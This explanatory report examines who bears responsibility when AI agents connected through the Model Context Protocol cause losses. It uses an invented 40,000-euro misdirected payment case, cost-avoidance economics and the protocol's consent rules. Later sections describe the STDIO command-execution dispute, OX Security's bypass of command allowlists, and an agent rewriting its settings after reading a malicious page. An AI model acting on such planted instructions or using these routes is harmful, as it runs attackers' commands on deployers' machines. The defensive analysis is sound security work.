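# Responsibility for AI agent failures when tools connect through a common protocol

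## Who are the parties when an agent calls a tool?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out in other programs. The model only produces text. Without tools, it suggests steps, such as opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email, and the user has to perform each one (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). In an agent, a surrounding program extracts the proposed action from the model's text, performs it, and returns the result so the model can choose the next step.

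The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released on 25 November 2024, is an open standard for connecting that surrounding program to outside software. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom link, as Anthropic explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). With a shared protocol, any compatible application can use any compatible tool, and their developers may never have heard of each other. If the combination loses somebody's money, it is unclear who should be held responsible.

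The question has quickly become practical. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software development kits (the ready-made code that programmers build on) in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one automated build system may fetch the same package many times a day, but actual tool calls have also risen. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) puts tool calls by ChatGPT users in August 2026 at 98 times their January level.

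Each version of the specification is named after its release date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. Its main change, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026), was to make every request self-contained, so that any copy of a tool server can handle it without a record of earlier ones. In November, the maintainers announced on the same blog that they plan to publish the next version on 30 March 2027 and then one every six months.

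### The roles, with an invented example

In an invented example, which this report calls the payment case, a wholesaler lets an agent pay its suppliers. The wholesaler bought the application that runs the agent from a software company. That company buys its language model from an AI company with which the wholesaler has no contract. The agent can use two tool servers, which are programs that offer tools through the protocol. The first reads supplier invoices and returns the amount due and the account to pay. A volunteer wrote it and gave it away as open-source software. The wholesaler found it in a public registry and runs a copy on its own computer. The second makes bank transfers, and the wholesaler's bank wrote and runs it.

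| Role | What the party does | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and supplies the language model | The AI company |
| Host maker | Writes the application that runs the agent (the host) | The software company |
| Server author | Writes and publishes a tool server | The volunteer; the bank |
| Server operator | Runs a tool server | The wholesaler; the bank |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work and grants it access | The wholesaler |
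| Registry | Lists tool servers for others to find | The public catalogue where the wholesaler found the invoice server |
| Protocol steward | Maintains the specification and the official kits | The foundation behind MCP |

The volunteer can correct the published invoice server but cannot change the copy on the wholesaler's computer, whereas the bank can fix its server for every customer at once.

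A listing in the official MCP registry is limited evidence of a server's quality. A working group of the MCP project runs the registry, and server maintainers describe their own servers in it (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2025). The registry checks that publishers own the names they publish under but, according to Model Context Protocol documentation, leaves the scanning of server code to others. Under *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* (Model Context Protocol), registry maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

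Even that last category still seems to be common. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally run servers at random from a registry census and tried to start each one. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, and 37.5% never started. A deployer also can't learn from the registry what a server's tools do. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) covers all 21,643 servers that the official registry held in August 2026, and no entry contains tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them.

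Many marketplaces besides the official registry also list servers. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) draws on 17 marketplaces, including one run by the Chinese company Baidu that had more than 45,000 entries. Most of these servers probably have few users. Among the 200 most-installed listings tracked by AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, ten account for 76.6% of the installs, so a fault in one of these few packages would reach many deployers.

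The protocol steward is the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which took over MCP from Anthropic in December 2025. Companies with other roles still do much of the design work. Google, a model provider, co-founded the working group that redesigned how messages travel for the July 2026 version. Anthropic wrote the original protocol, supplies the Claude models, makes host applications for them, and keeps a directory that listed over 950 tool servers in July, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A claim that Anthropic was responsible for an agent's mistake could therefore refer to any of these four jobs. The payment case assigns most of the roles to separate parties to make the rules for each easier to see.

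### One tool call, step by step

Suppose an employee of the wholesaler tells the agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The host keeps a separate connection to each tool server through a small component called a client.

The host first requests a list of tools from each server. For every tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of accepted inputs. The server author wrote this text, the server operator controls which version is live, and the list can change over time. At this stage, both the host and the operator can see everything that passes between them.

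The host then copies the descriptions into the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. The host maker wrote the code that does this, and the host maker and the deployer usually add their own instructions. A volunteer's sentences thus sit in the same context as the wholesaler's orders. An outsider can now supply more than a few descriptions. Since November 2026, servers connected to Claude can also supply "skills", sets of instructions for longer jobs. The model loads these skills when it needs them, and they change whenever the server does (Anthropic, *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude*, 2026).

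The parties don't all see the same amount of the interaction. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into one another. If the model runs on the model provider's computers, the provider also receives whatever context the host sends. The volunteer, whose program runs on somebody else's machine, sees nothing unless the program sends information back.

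Next the model proposes a call, which for the invoice would be the name of a tool and an invoice number. No programmer wrote the call. Its content depends on the provider's training, the host maker's and deployer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the employee's request, and it is often hard to say afterwards how much each contributed. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them without the user naming them.

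The call has no effect on the outside world until the host maker's code lets it through. In a typical business product, the deployer sets the rule for which tools run freely and which need a person's approval. The protocol's maintainers recommend, but do not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

A user's approval also covers only what the host can show. The maintainers concede this about their draft for file uploads, described in a 10 November 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol Blog. The host gets the user's approval before it knows where the server will direct the file, so the approval doesn't cover the destination. If no user is present, approval depends on a policy set in advance.

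Once the host allows the call, it sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, which acts on them. The server usually needs a credential proving that it may open the invoice archive or move the money. *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) explains the two usual arrangements. A local server, such as the wholesaler's invoice reader, is a program that the host starts on the same computer, and its credential can come from that computer's settings. A remote server, such as the bank's, receives an access token with each request.

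The person who triggered the payment may never have granted that access. In Claude's business products, for example, an administrator can authorise a connection once for the whole organisation, which Anthropic describes as "zero-touch setup" for employees.

The server author wrote the code that acts, and the server operator controls that code and can log what it does. The operator can see the inputs, the software that sent them and the effect on its own systems, but ordinarily not the conversation that led to the request. However, a server can respond to a call by requesting a missing detail or a confirmation from the user, and the host then resends the call with the answer. Supabase, which hosts databases, intends to use this feature before its tools run a query that would delete data.

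Finally, the result goes back to the host, which adds it to the model's context, and the model proposes the next call. This is how information gets from one server to another even though the servers cannot see each other. The invoice server returns the account number as a result, which passes through the model's context to the bank's server as an input. The bank sees a valid token, an amount and an account number. Only the host can see the whole chain, unless the parties have added tracing fields to their messages.

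An older feature called "sampling" made these boundaries harder to draw because it let a tool server request that the host have its model write something for the server. Park points out that this left unclear who should choose the model, obtain the user's approval, control the cost and defend against malicious instructions. Under the July 2026 version, developers are supposed to stop building on sampling, although it will keep working for at least a year.

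### What goes wrong in the payment case

The invoice is for 40,000 euros. The agent sends the money to a stranger's account, the stranger withdraws it, and the supplier still expects to be paid. This case has three variants.

In variant A, a bug in the invoice server makes it return the account number from a different company's invoice. The model copies that number correctly into the payment call, an employee approves the payment, and the bank's server carries it out.

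In variant B, the invoice server returns the right account number, but the model fills in the payment call with the account number from an older invoice that is still in its context. An employee again approves the payment.

In variant C, the wholesaler had turned off the host's approval step for large payments, so nobody reviewed the transfer before it was sent. The underlying error may have come from the server or the model.

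In each variant, the bank sees an authorised customer order a transfer to an existing account, so it cannot tell the variants apart. Telling A from B requires the host's copy of what the invoice server returned.

The approval step is also less useful in variant A than in variant B. In B, the model proposes a different number from the one the invoice server returned, so an employee who compares the payment with the data on the screen will find the mismatch. In A, the two numbers match but are both wrong, and the employee would have to open the original invoice to notice. So when the wholesaler switches approval off in variant C, it loses a fairly good check on the model and a rather poor one on the invoice server.

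### Four senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the 40,000 euros?" is really four questions, and people in different jobs will hear different ones.

An engineer will probably hear a question about whose component or decision caused the loss. A loss can have several causes. The bug in variant A did harm only because the wholesaler had installed the program and connected it to something that could pay. In variant C, switching off approval removed a chance to catch the wrong account number, though it did not produce the number. We can only guess whether the employee would have caught it.

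A regulator tends to take the word to mean a duty set by law, such as keeping logs, testing a product or reporting an incident. A party can breach such a duty without causing a loss, or the reverse. Any fine normally goes to the state, so it doesn't compensate the wholesaler.

The wholesaler's lawyer wants to know who owes compensation. That depends on contracts and liability law as well as on what caused the loss. A contract can make a company pay for a loss that somebody else's software caused, or it can leave the loss with the party that suffered it. Whoever owes compensation may also be unable to pay it, which is a real concern if that person is an unpaid volunteer.

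An analyst who enters the case in a database of AI incidents must also name the company involved. That entry has no legal force of its own, but it may shape what journalists, insurers and lawmakers believe about which products fail. Working from little more than a news report, the analyst might enter the AI company because readers know its name, even though its model copied the number correctly in variant A.

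## What changes when a standard replaces custom integrations?

If the wholesaler had ordered its payment agent before MCP existed, the software company would have built a custom integration, with one link to the invoice archive and another to the bank. Its programmers would have known which systems they were joining, tested the result on sample invoices, and delivered it under a contract. If the agent then sent 40,000 euros to a stranger, the wholesaler would know to take the problem to the software company, because making the two links work together had plainly been its job. The company might, however, have capped its liability or gone out of business.

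With MCP, the volunteer wrote the invoice server and the software company wrote its host, both to the same specification. The two programs may run together for the first time on the wholesaler's computer, with real invoices.

### The arithmetic of pairings

To connect each of 20 hosts to each of 500 tool servers with custom integrations, programmers have to write 20 × 500 = 10,000 links. With a common protocol, each host and each server needs only one implementation, for a total of 20 + 500 = 520. Reducing the work to about a nineteenth is the main reason to have a standard.

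There are still 10,000 possible pairings, however. If every server author tests the server with three hosts before publishing it, that covers 1,500 pairings and leaves 85% untested. Agents also use several servers at once. There are 124,750 ways to pick two servers out of 500, so 20 hosts allow almost 2.5 million combinations of one host and two servers, and the payment case is one of them. These figures are low, since the official registry alone lists more than 40 times as many servers.

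Without a standard, companies would have built and tested only the few hundred custom links that paid for themselves, not all 10,000, and people would have done the rest of the work by hand. Many of the untested pairings are therefore new uses of software that did not replace a tested integration.

Following the protocol also proves less than a joint test does. The protocol specifies the format of messages, so a host can confirm that the invoice server returned an account number in the expected format, but this doesn't show that the account belongs to the supplier.

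### The missing contract

Privity is the direct contractual relationship that a claimant usually needs to sue on a contract. In the payment case, three of the ten pairs among the five main parties have a commercial contract. The wholesaler has contracts with the software company and the bank, and the software company has one with the AI company. The volunteer's only legal tie to the wholesaler is the open-source licence that came with the program.

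The model provider has no contract with the volunteer who wrote the server, although each one's product uses the other's output. No agreement between them requires the model to interpret tool descriptions correctly, the descriptions to be accurate, or the volunteer to give warning of a new version.

An injured party may still have a claim outside contract, for example for negligence. But the missing contract matters long before anyone sues, because the two sides had no occasion to agree who would check what. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a similar difficulty in European data protection law. Organisations that jointly control the use of personal data must divide the legal duties among themselves, and it is unclear how they can do so if they don't know of each other.

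### Choices, changes and combinations

In a custom integration, programmers choose the tools before the product ships. Under MCP, the deployer chooses the servers, and the model then chooses among their tools while the agent runs. If the wholesaler installs a second invoice reader, the agent might use one for Monday's payments and the other for Tuesday's. Cobbe and colleagues write that in AI supply chains generally, the route data takes can depend on what earlier components return, so the full list of participants may become apparent only after the chain has produced its result. A party that must assess risks in advance may therefore have to do so without knowing every participant.

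Approvals can also go out of date. The wholesaler approved the bank's payment tool after reading its description, but the bank can later rewrite that description, and the model will work from the new text. In a custom integration, the team that changes a link would normally retest it with the system on the other end. A host can store the approved wording and ask for approval again when it changes, but someone at the wholesaler then has to judge whether the change matters.

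Some failures have no faulty component. Suppose the invoice server returns amounts in cents and the bank's tool expects euros, as the documentation for each states. An invoice for 40,000 euros arrives as 4,000,000. If the model usually converts the figure but occasionally fails to, the agent will sometimes order a payment a hundred times too large. The volunteer and the bank could each test their own server for years without seeing this error. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, list such interactions, which may appear only once the system is running, among the reasons a business may not know the risks of the AI it uses. Separate tests by each supplier don't rule out such failures because, as Cobbe and colleagues note, statistical guarantees for individual components may fail when somebody combines them.

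### Records and repairs

A standard also makes logging easier, because every MCP tool call has a name, inputs and a result in the same general layout, whoever wrote the server. The software company can write one logging routine for all 500 servers, whereas 500 custom links might each keep different records, or none. In the payment case, such a log would be enough to tell variant A from variant B, but it only helps if the host keeps it and the wholesaler can get it.

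Repairs can also be quicker. If one of the official software kits has a flaw, its maintainers can fix it once, whereas the owners of thousands of custom links would each have to find and fix their own version. Somebody still has to update existing copies, such as the wholesaler's. But until the flaw is fixed, it affects everybody who built on the kit. The dispute over MCP's local transport, the channel between a host and a server on the same computer, concerns an alleged flaw of this kind.

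Older research is mixed on whether software made of separate, replaceable modules fails less often, according to *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022). Some studies found that modular programs needed fewer repairs and were easier to fix. Others found that too many small modules caused problems of their own, and some researchers blamed errors at the interfaces, where modules exchange information. A protocol gives those interfaces a common form, but it also creates many more of them.

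### Many hands and modular software

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands" in computing in 1996. When many people contribute to a system that causes harm, "it may not be obvious who is to blame", because the most visible cause is often not the decision that mattered. In variant A, the most visible causes are the model that proposed the payment and the employee who approved it, but the decisive mistake was in code that the volunteer may have written a year earlier.

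*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) sets out four levels at which Nissenbaum found the problem:

- inside a company, where no one person makes all the development decisions;
- between the groups of engineers who write different modules, some of which come from outside;
- between separate software systems that depend on each other;
- between software and hardware.

MCP mainly adds to the third level. The paper extends the argument to machine learning, where developers build on models that many people helped make. It still treats tracing a harm back through the components as a solvable technical problem, which fits the case for uniform records.

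Tracing doesn't help much if the people at each step think the problem belongs to somebody else. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many could name possible harms but thought someone else in the chain should deal with them. One compared his work to building pipe-making equipment that somebody else uses to produce gun barrels. Another had built a translation demo from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the open-source framework underneath it, because he hadn't written it, and he expected the next engineer to deal with biased translations. "I believe that the final responsibility lies at the client's side," he said.

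The interviewees generally thought that control grows as a product gets closer to a particular use. Yet a technical lead at a company supplying finished applications to defence clients was also glad to leave customers to the programme managers. Widder and Nafus conclude that modular work lets people at any stage treat responsibility as lying elsewhere.

The interviews are good evidence of how this reasoning works, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because Widder and Nafus found participants partly through existing contacts and referrals. The interviews also predate MCP. The later papers *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and *No One to Blame* (2026) both describe responsibility thinning out between organisations, but they cite Widder and Nafus for the point, so they add less confirmation than independent findings would.

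Participants are limited by what they know as well as by their motivation. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a participant can't see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little beyond that. The horizon may be even closer for the volunteer, because somebody who gives software away through a public catalogue may not know any of its users.

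### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

Economists of law often put blame aside and look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost. The idea comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* explains that he wanted to replace much of the inquiry into fault with simpler rules that make this party pay. The aim is to minimise the total cost of accidents, which includes the harm, the precautions against it, the burden of bearing the risk and the cost of running the legal system.

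Suppose the bug in variant A affects one payment in 10,000. The wholesaler makes 2,000 payments a year. To keep the sums simple, every payment is for 40,000 euros and nobody recovers a misdirected one. The expected loss is

2,000 × 1/10,000 × 40,000 = 8,000 euros a year,

or one loss of 40,000 euros every five years on average. The table sets invented prevention costs against it. It leaves out the registry and the protocol steward, which could catch this bug only by reviewing invoice servers one by one.

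| Party | Precaution | Cost per year (euros) | Expected loss avoided, minus cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Tests each release on files containing several companies' invoices | 600 | 7,400 |
| Software company | Makes the host compare each account number with the wholesaler's supplier records | 2,500 | 5,500 |
| Bank | Calls the wholesaler before the first payment to any new account (300 calls at 15 euros) | 4,500 | 3,500 |
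| Wholesaler | Has an employee open the original invoice for every payment (2,000 checks at 3 euros) | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| AI company | Trains the model to notice implausible account numbers | 30,000 | −22,000 |

We assume for now that any one of these precautions prevents the error completely, as in Feldman and Frost's *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*. The volunteer is then the cheapest cost avoider by a wide margin.

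But the volunteer doesn't know any of these figures and can't see that the wholesaler connected the program to a bank. For all the volunteer knows, it is used for bookkeeping, where a wrong account number does little harm. The volunteer also gains nothing from the tests, which cost 600 euros and save somebody else 8,000.

Legal liability is supposed to supply that incentive, but it may not work on a person with little money. If the volunteer has only 2,000 euros to lose, a one-in-five chance of a claim each year has an expected cost of 400 euros, which is less than the tests cost. A volunteer who takes the threat seriously can avoid it at no cost by no longer publishing the program.

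*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) argues that when the cheapest avoider is unknown, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act. Here that could be the wholesaler, which knows what it installed and could pay the volunteer 600 euros for the tests. The volunteer couldn't seek out the wholesaler in the same way.

The wholesaler would first have to know there is a problem. At this error rate, it has about an 82% chance of going a year without a misdirected payment, and a 37% chance of going five years. It could easily conclude that the server was reliable. A software company with 50 such customers would expect ten errors a year among them. If the customers report the errors, the company will learn of the bug much sooner, and it could arrange for the tests or build its own check.

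The ranking also depends on how well each precaution works. If the volunteer's tests catch only half of the errors, they leave an expected loss of 4,000 euros, for a total cost of 4,600 euros. The software company's check costs 2,500 euros and leaves no expected loss, so the company is the cheapest avoider. This holds whenever the tests miss more than about 24% of the errors. If the tests miss half of the errors and the company's check independently misses a fifth, the cheapest arrangement is for both parties to act, at a total cost of 3,900 euros. A rule based on finding one cheapest avoider fits this situation badly. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) finds that splitting a loss may sometimes be the better rule.

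In variant B, the volunteer's tests would not catch the error, because it came from the model. The software company's comparison with supplier records would catch it in both variants, which is a fairly strong reason to look to the host maker when nobody can establish the cause. However, a general-purpose host has no built-in way to identify which tool results are account numbers, so the wholesaler would have to supply its records and specify where to apply the check.

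The number of users also matters, because sharing a component can make an expensive precaution worthwhile. The AI company's precaution, training the model, is a waste of money for one wholesaler. With four similar customers, the expected losses come to 32,000 euros, and training the model is worth 30,000 if nobody else acts. A single customer's figures will not show this.

Even parties that can afford to pay may take too few precautions. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows the other's costs. Each party's precaution lowers the expected liability of both, so each is tempted to leave precautions to the other. The paper calls this a "tragedy of common safety".

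In a simplified example, suppose the bank and the wholesaler each think a court is equally likely to hold either of them liable for a loss of 8,000 euros. Each then expects to pay half, or 4,000. The bank's precaution costs 4,500 and the wholesaler's 6,000, so neither acts, even though the bank could have prevented the whole loss by spending 4,500.

The bank and the wholesaler have a contract and could settle this between themselves, but the volunteer and the AI company can't. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's model fits the second pair better because it assumes that the parties have no practical way to agree in advance. They prefer to fine anyone who skips a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. They acknowledge that this describes an ideal regulator and leaves out problems such as industry influence. For agents, a regulator would also have to know which precautions to require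 for millions of possible combinations.

### Does a standard blur roles or clarify them?

MCP weakens part of critics' complaint that long AI supply chains spread responsibility until nobody has enough of it to act. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman et al., 2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor records let each participant plausibly blame another. MCP gives the host and server defined jobs, and its messages have a form that people can log. The paper also criticises AI supply chains for lacking modularity (parts that a buyer can swap) and redundancy (spares to swap in). MCP provides some of both. For example, a wholesaler that distrusts its invoice server can try another without rewriting the host.

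Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the roles are already clear. He starts from the principle that nobody can make a promise on another's behalf, so whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. The model's operator is responsible for accepting a prompt and responding to it. The agent, meaning the program around the model, is responsible for acting on the model's reply and for accepting what tools return, but the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility. Burgess holds tool providers responsible mainly for serious bugs, and he acknowledges that real cases will more often end in a compromise than with one party taking all the blame.

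Burgess's rule is close to what the translation engineer told Widder and Nafus, that the client at the end of the chain is responsible. Widder and Nafus treat that view as a symptom, whereas Burgess treats it as a principle. The payment case gives some support to Widder and Nafus. In variant A, Burgess's rule would require the agent to reject the wrong account number, but nothing in the message shows that it is wrong. On the invented figures, the wholesaler's check for the error costs ten times as much as the volunteer's. The rule may therefore assign responsibility to a party that is badly placed to prevent the loss.

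Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible to the regulator, while adding duties for others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded their research, although the proposal would probably increase the duties of companies like Microsoft. The proposal suits the payment case better than a single rule about the end of the chain, but it requires somebody to assess all four factors for every party, and most of that information is not visible to the other parties.

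On balance, a shared protocol makes it easier to establish which program did what. But it also removes the integrator, the company that had agreed to make the programs work together. That job now tends to fall to the deployer, because the deployer installs the parts. A large bank has staff who can do it, but the wholesaler may not realise that it has taken the job on.

Widder and Nafus suggest strengthening the links between companies by having customers routinely question their suppliers and back up the answers with contracts. The wholesaler can do this with the software company and the bank. For the invoice server, it would have to buy a commercial product with a contract, or pay somebody to test and maintain the volunteer's server.

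## Who answers for a flaw in the protocol itself?

The MCP project's specification and security policy describe how much responsibility the project takes for flaws in the specification and the official software development kits. The specification sets rules for hosts and servers, and the security policy defines which faults the maintainers treat as their own.

### What the specification requires

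The specification follows a convention from internet standards, in which words such as MUST and SHOULD have a technical meaning only when written in capitals. MUST marks a condition for conforming to the standard, while SHOULD marks advice that an implementer may set aside for a good reason.

A June 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" and that users must understand every operations they agree to. These are its broadest statements about consent, but the lower-case "must" lacks the formal force of a capitalized MUST. The draft also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce these principles and says that implementers SHOULD build consent into their own applications, which is a recommendation rather than a requirement. A host that calls some tools without asking can therefore still conform to the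 standard.

| Rule | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only access tokens issued for that server | Tool servers | Binding |
| Check which login service issued a code before exchanging it for a token | Hosts | Binding |
| Show the full command and get approval before a one-click installation of a local server | Hosts | Binding |
| Run local servers in a sandbox, a confined space with little access to the rest of the computer | Hosts | Advice |
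| Build consent and access controls into the application | Hosts and servers | Advice |
| Get the user's consent before calling any tool | Hosts | Lower-case principle |
| Understand what a tool does before authorising it | Users | Lower-case principle |

The binding rules deal mostly with credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires implementers to follow the security practices of OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a server must reject any token meant for a different service. One reason is that if a server passes tokens along, the receiving service's logs may show the wrong sender. The July 2026 version added a check on login services, which according to the Model Context Protocol Blog fixes a flaw that let an attacker mix up two such services.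 So the maintainers sometimes accept that a flaw belongs to the protocol and change the rules to fix it.

These rules apply only to servers that use authorisation, which is optional, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) notes in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) introduced the rule on one-click installation. Some hosts let a user add a local server by clicking a link, and a malicious link could run any command on the user's computer. The host must now display the whole command, warn that it may be dangerous, and stop if the user refuses. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command anyway. The rule doesn't change the protocol's messages, so a tool server can't use them to check whether the host showed the warning.

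The MCP specification has some binding security requirements, as the rules above show, but it leaves most of what an agent does with its tools to the host maker and the deployer. A draft that one contributor submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, goes too far in claiming that the specification has no such requirements.

Nobody clearly breaks a binding rule in any of the three variants of the payment case. In variant A, the invoice server returned the wrong account number in a valid message. In variant B, the model chose the wrong number, and the specification has no rule about what a model proposes. In variant C, switching off approval went only against advice. If somebody does break a binding rule, the maintainers can't fine them or withdraw their product, though a claimant's lawyer could use the breach as evidence of carelessness.

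Redesigning the protocol can also move work from one party to another. Since July, a server that must keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can give the host an identifier to send back with each later request. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that this "puts more responsibility on tool authors", who must limit what each identifier allows and make it expire. If they don't, anyone who obtains the identifier might be able to use it.

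### What the maintainers count as a vulnerability

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* covers flaws in the specification and the official software development kits. The maintainers accept reports of login bypasses, leaked tokens, injection bugs (in which a program treats outside text as a command) and faults that let one customer reach another's data. When a flaw is reported in one kit, the maintainers check whether the kits for other programming languages share it, so that they can release the fixes together. If the cause lies in the specification, they commit only to discussing it with the specification's maintainers. The protocol also has a security group that examines new threats and passes them to the working group responsible for the subject.

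The policy also lists intentional behaviours that the maintainers do not regard as vulnerabilities. One of the most common involves STDIO ("standard input and output"), the local transport, where the host and server may have equal access to the computer's files. The maintainers reason that a malicious server can already run any code it contains once somebody starts it, so the software development kit (SDK) does not try to protect the host from it. They add that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges is responsible for enforcing those limits.

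The wholesaler runs the volunteer's invoice server this way. Under the policy, the wholesaler is responsible for keeping that program away from the wholesaler's other files, or the software company is if its host offers a sandbox. Reports remain in scope if an attacker can also reach the faulty code through a remote connection or use it to escape a sandbox.

### The dispute over STDIO

To start a local server, the host takes a command from its settings and hands it to the operating system. The official SDKs run the command without checking that it starts an MCP server. If it starts some other program, the connection fails, but that program has already run.

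This is fairly safe when the owner of the computer wrote the settings. The Agentic AI Foundation says MCP's designers originally had that situation in mind, with one application, such as Claude Desktop, talking to a process on the same machine. It is much more dangerous when a developer builds a web application on the same kit and lets visitors influence the command, because an outsider may then be able to take over the computer that runs the application.

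OX Security, which sells software security tools, reported the behaviour to Anthropic in January 2026. Anthropic amended its guidance to urge caution with STDIO but did not change the code. In April, OX Security published *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, which describes the behaviour as a critical flaw in the design of the official kits.

The numbers in that title need some care. The 150 million figure counts software downloads, and downloading a kit doesn't make a computer vulnerable unless the application built on it lets outsiders influence the command. OX counted more than 7,000 servers that were reachable from the internet, and the figure of 200,000 is its upper estimate of vulnerable installations. It also counted over 200 open-source projects. The strongest evidence is much smaller in scale: OX ran its own commands on six live services, which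 shows that real developers had made the mistake. (It also got a harmless test server into nine of eleven registries.)

According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", described the way STDIO starts programs as a secure default, and said that developers were responsible for sanitising input, which means checking for or removing dangerous text before using it. SecurityWeek reports that the common response among companies was to do nothing and suggest that the behaviour was by design. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* says that LangChain, Amazon's AWS Labs, NVIDIA and the maker of GitHub Copilot, among others, rejected its reports. Their reasons were that the product exists to let users run code, that it is only a transport layer and developers must secure what they build on it, or that a sandbox already contains the damage.

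Each party can repeat the argument about transport layers. Anthropic may leave the check to a company that writes an adapter for the kit. That company may leave it to an application developer, who may assume that the kit handles it. Widder and Nafus found the same habit among AI engineers before MCP existed.

OX wanted Anthropic to make the change once, in the kits. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, lists four proposals:

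- start only servers described in a fixed manifest, instead of accepting any command;
- block high-risk programs by default with a list of permitted commands;
- make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command can include changeable parts;
- require marketplaces to verify developers' identities and signed security manifests.

OX's own findings are evidence against relying on a list of permitted commands. Two products, Upsonic and Flowise, already had such lists, and OX bypassed both because some permitted programs could start others. The "dangerous mode" seems more promising because it would make the risk hard to overlook, though it would not stop a determined developer. OX overstates the effect of changing the kits when it promises that this would protect everyone instantly, since each product would still have to adopt the new version.

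A week after the report came out, Ben Hirschberg (2026) argued in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* that OX had singled out Anthropic for a common practice. Hirschberg, the chief technology officer of ARMO, another security vendor, accepts that the affected products had real bugs. But he points out that many programming tools read a settings file and run a command from it. Installing a package with npm, the standard tool for JavaScript, can run a script written by the package's author, and criminals used this in 2025 to spread a worm through more than 795 packages. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code, has started programs from a similar file since about 2015.

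Hirschberg thinks tools should be compared by how hard they make it to run an unwanted command. He ranks MCP in the middle, because hosts such as Claude Desktop and Cursor prompt the user to approve each server and then need a restart. direnv, which he rates as strong, prompts for approval again whenever its configuration file changes, while some other tools never prompt at all.

The comparison works well for a programmer's own computer but is less convincing for the web applications that make up most of OX's list. In those applications, the person adding a server may be the attacker, so asking for their approval achieves nothing. Hirschberg's ranking doesn't cover this situation. He does identify one new risk. The older tools were built on the assumption that a human would look at the settings file, but an AI agent can rewrite it after reading a malicious web page. He regards this as a problem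 for all such tools rather than for Anthropic in particular.

The NSA's guidance, published a month later, partly supports both sides. The agency says MCP had a "flexible and underspecified design" from the start, and calls for clearer specifications as well as more careful implementation. It concludes that, for now, security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

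Much of the disagreement depends on what each party can know. The command the kit receives usually doesn't show whether the computer's owner or a stranger chose it. The application developer can tell, having built the page where people enter it, and is therefore the natural party to block outsiders. But the kit's maintainers know that developers keep making this mistake, and they could easily add a warning or an extra step for all of them. Both precautions seem worthwhile, and in its answer Anthropic explains only why developers need to take theirs.

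### How one design choice became many CVEs

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2026-30623. A company can use the identifier to check whether it uses the affected product and whether a fix exists. The US non-profit MITRE has long run the programme with government money. It authorises other organisations, including GitHub and many software makers, to assign identifiers within an agreed area. An identifier means that one of these organisations accepted a report as a vulnerability, but it does not establish legal fault.

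The maintainers of the official MCP kits assess each report, and GitHub then assigns any CVE number. The protocol received no CVE for STDIO's behaviour because the maintainers regard it as intentional. The products built on the kits did receive CVEs, because their developers or other organisations that assign them accepted that outsiders should not have been able to run commands there.

The programme's counting rules encourage this result. Broadly, a flaw in a standard gets a single identifier if nobody can follow the standard without inheriting it. If the standard can be used safely, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own identifier. Many separate CVEs are therefore consistent with Anthropic's claim that the fault lay with developers, even though OX cites them as evidence of a single root cause.

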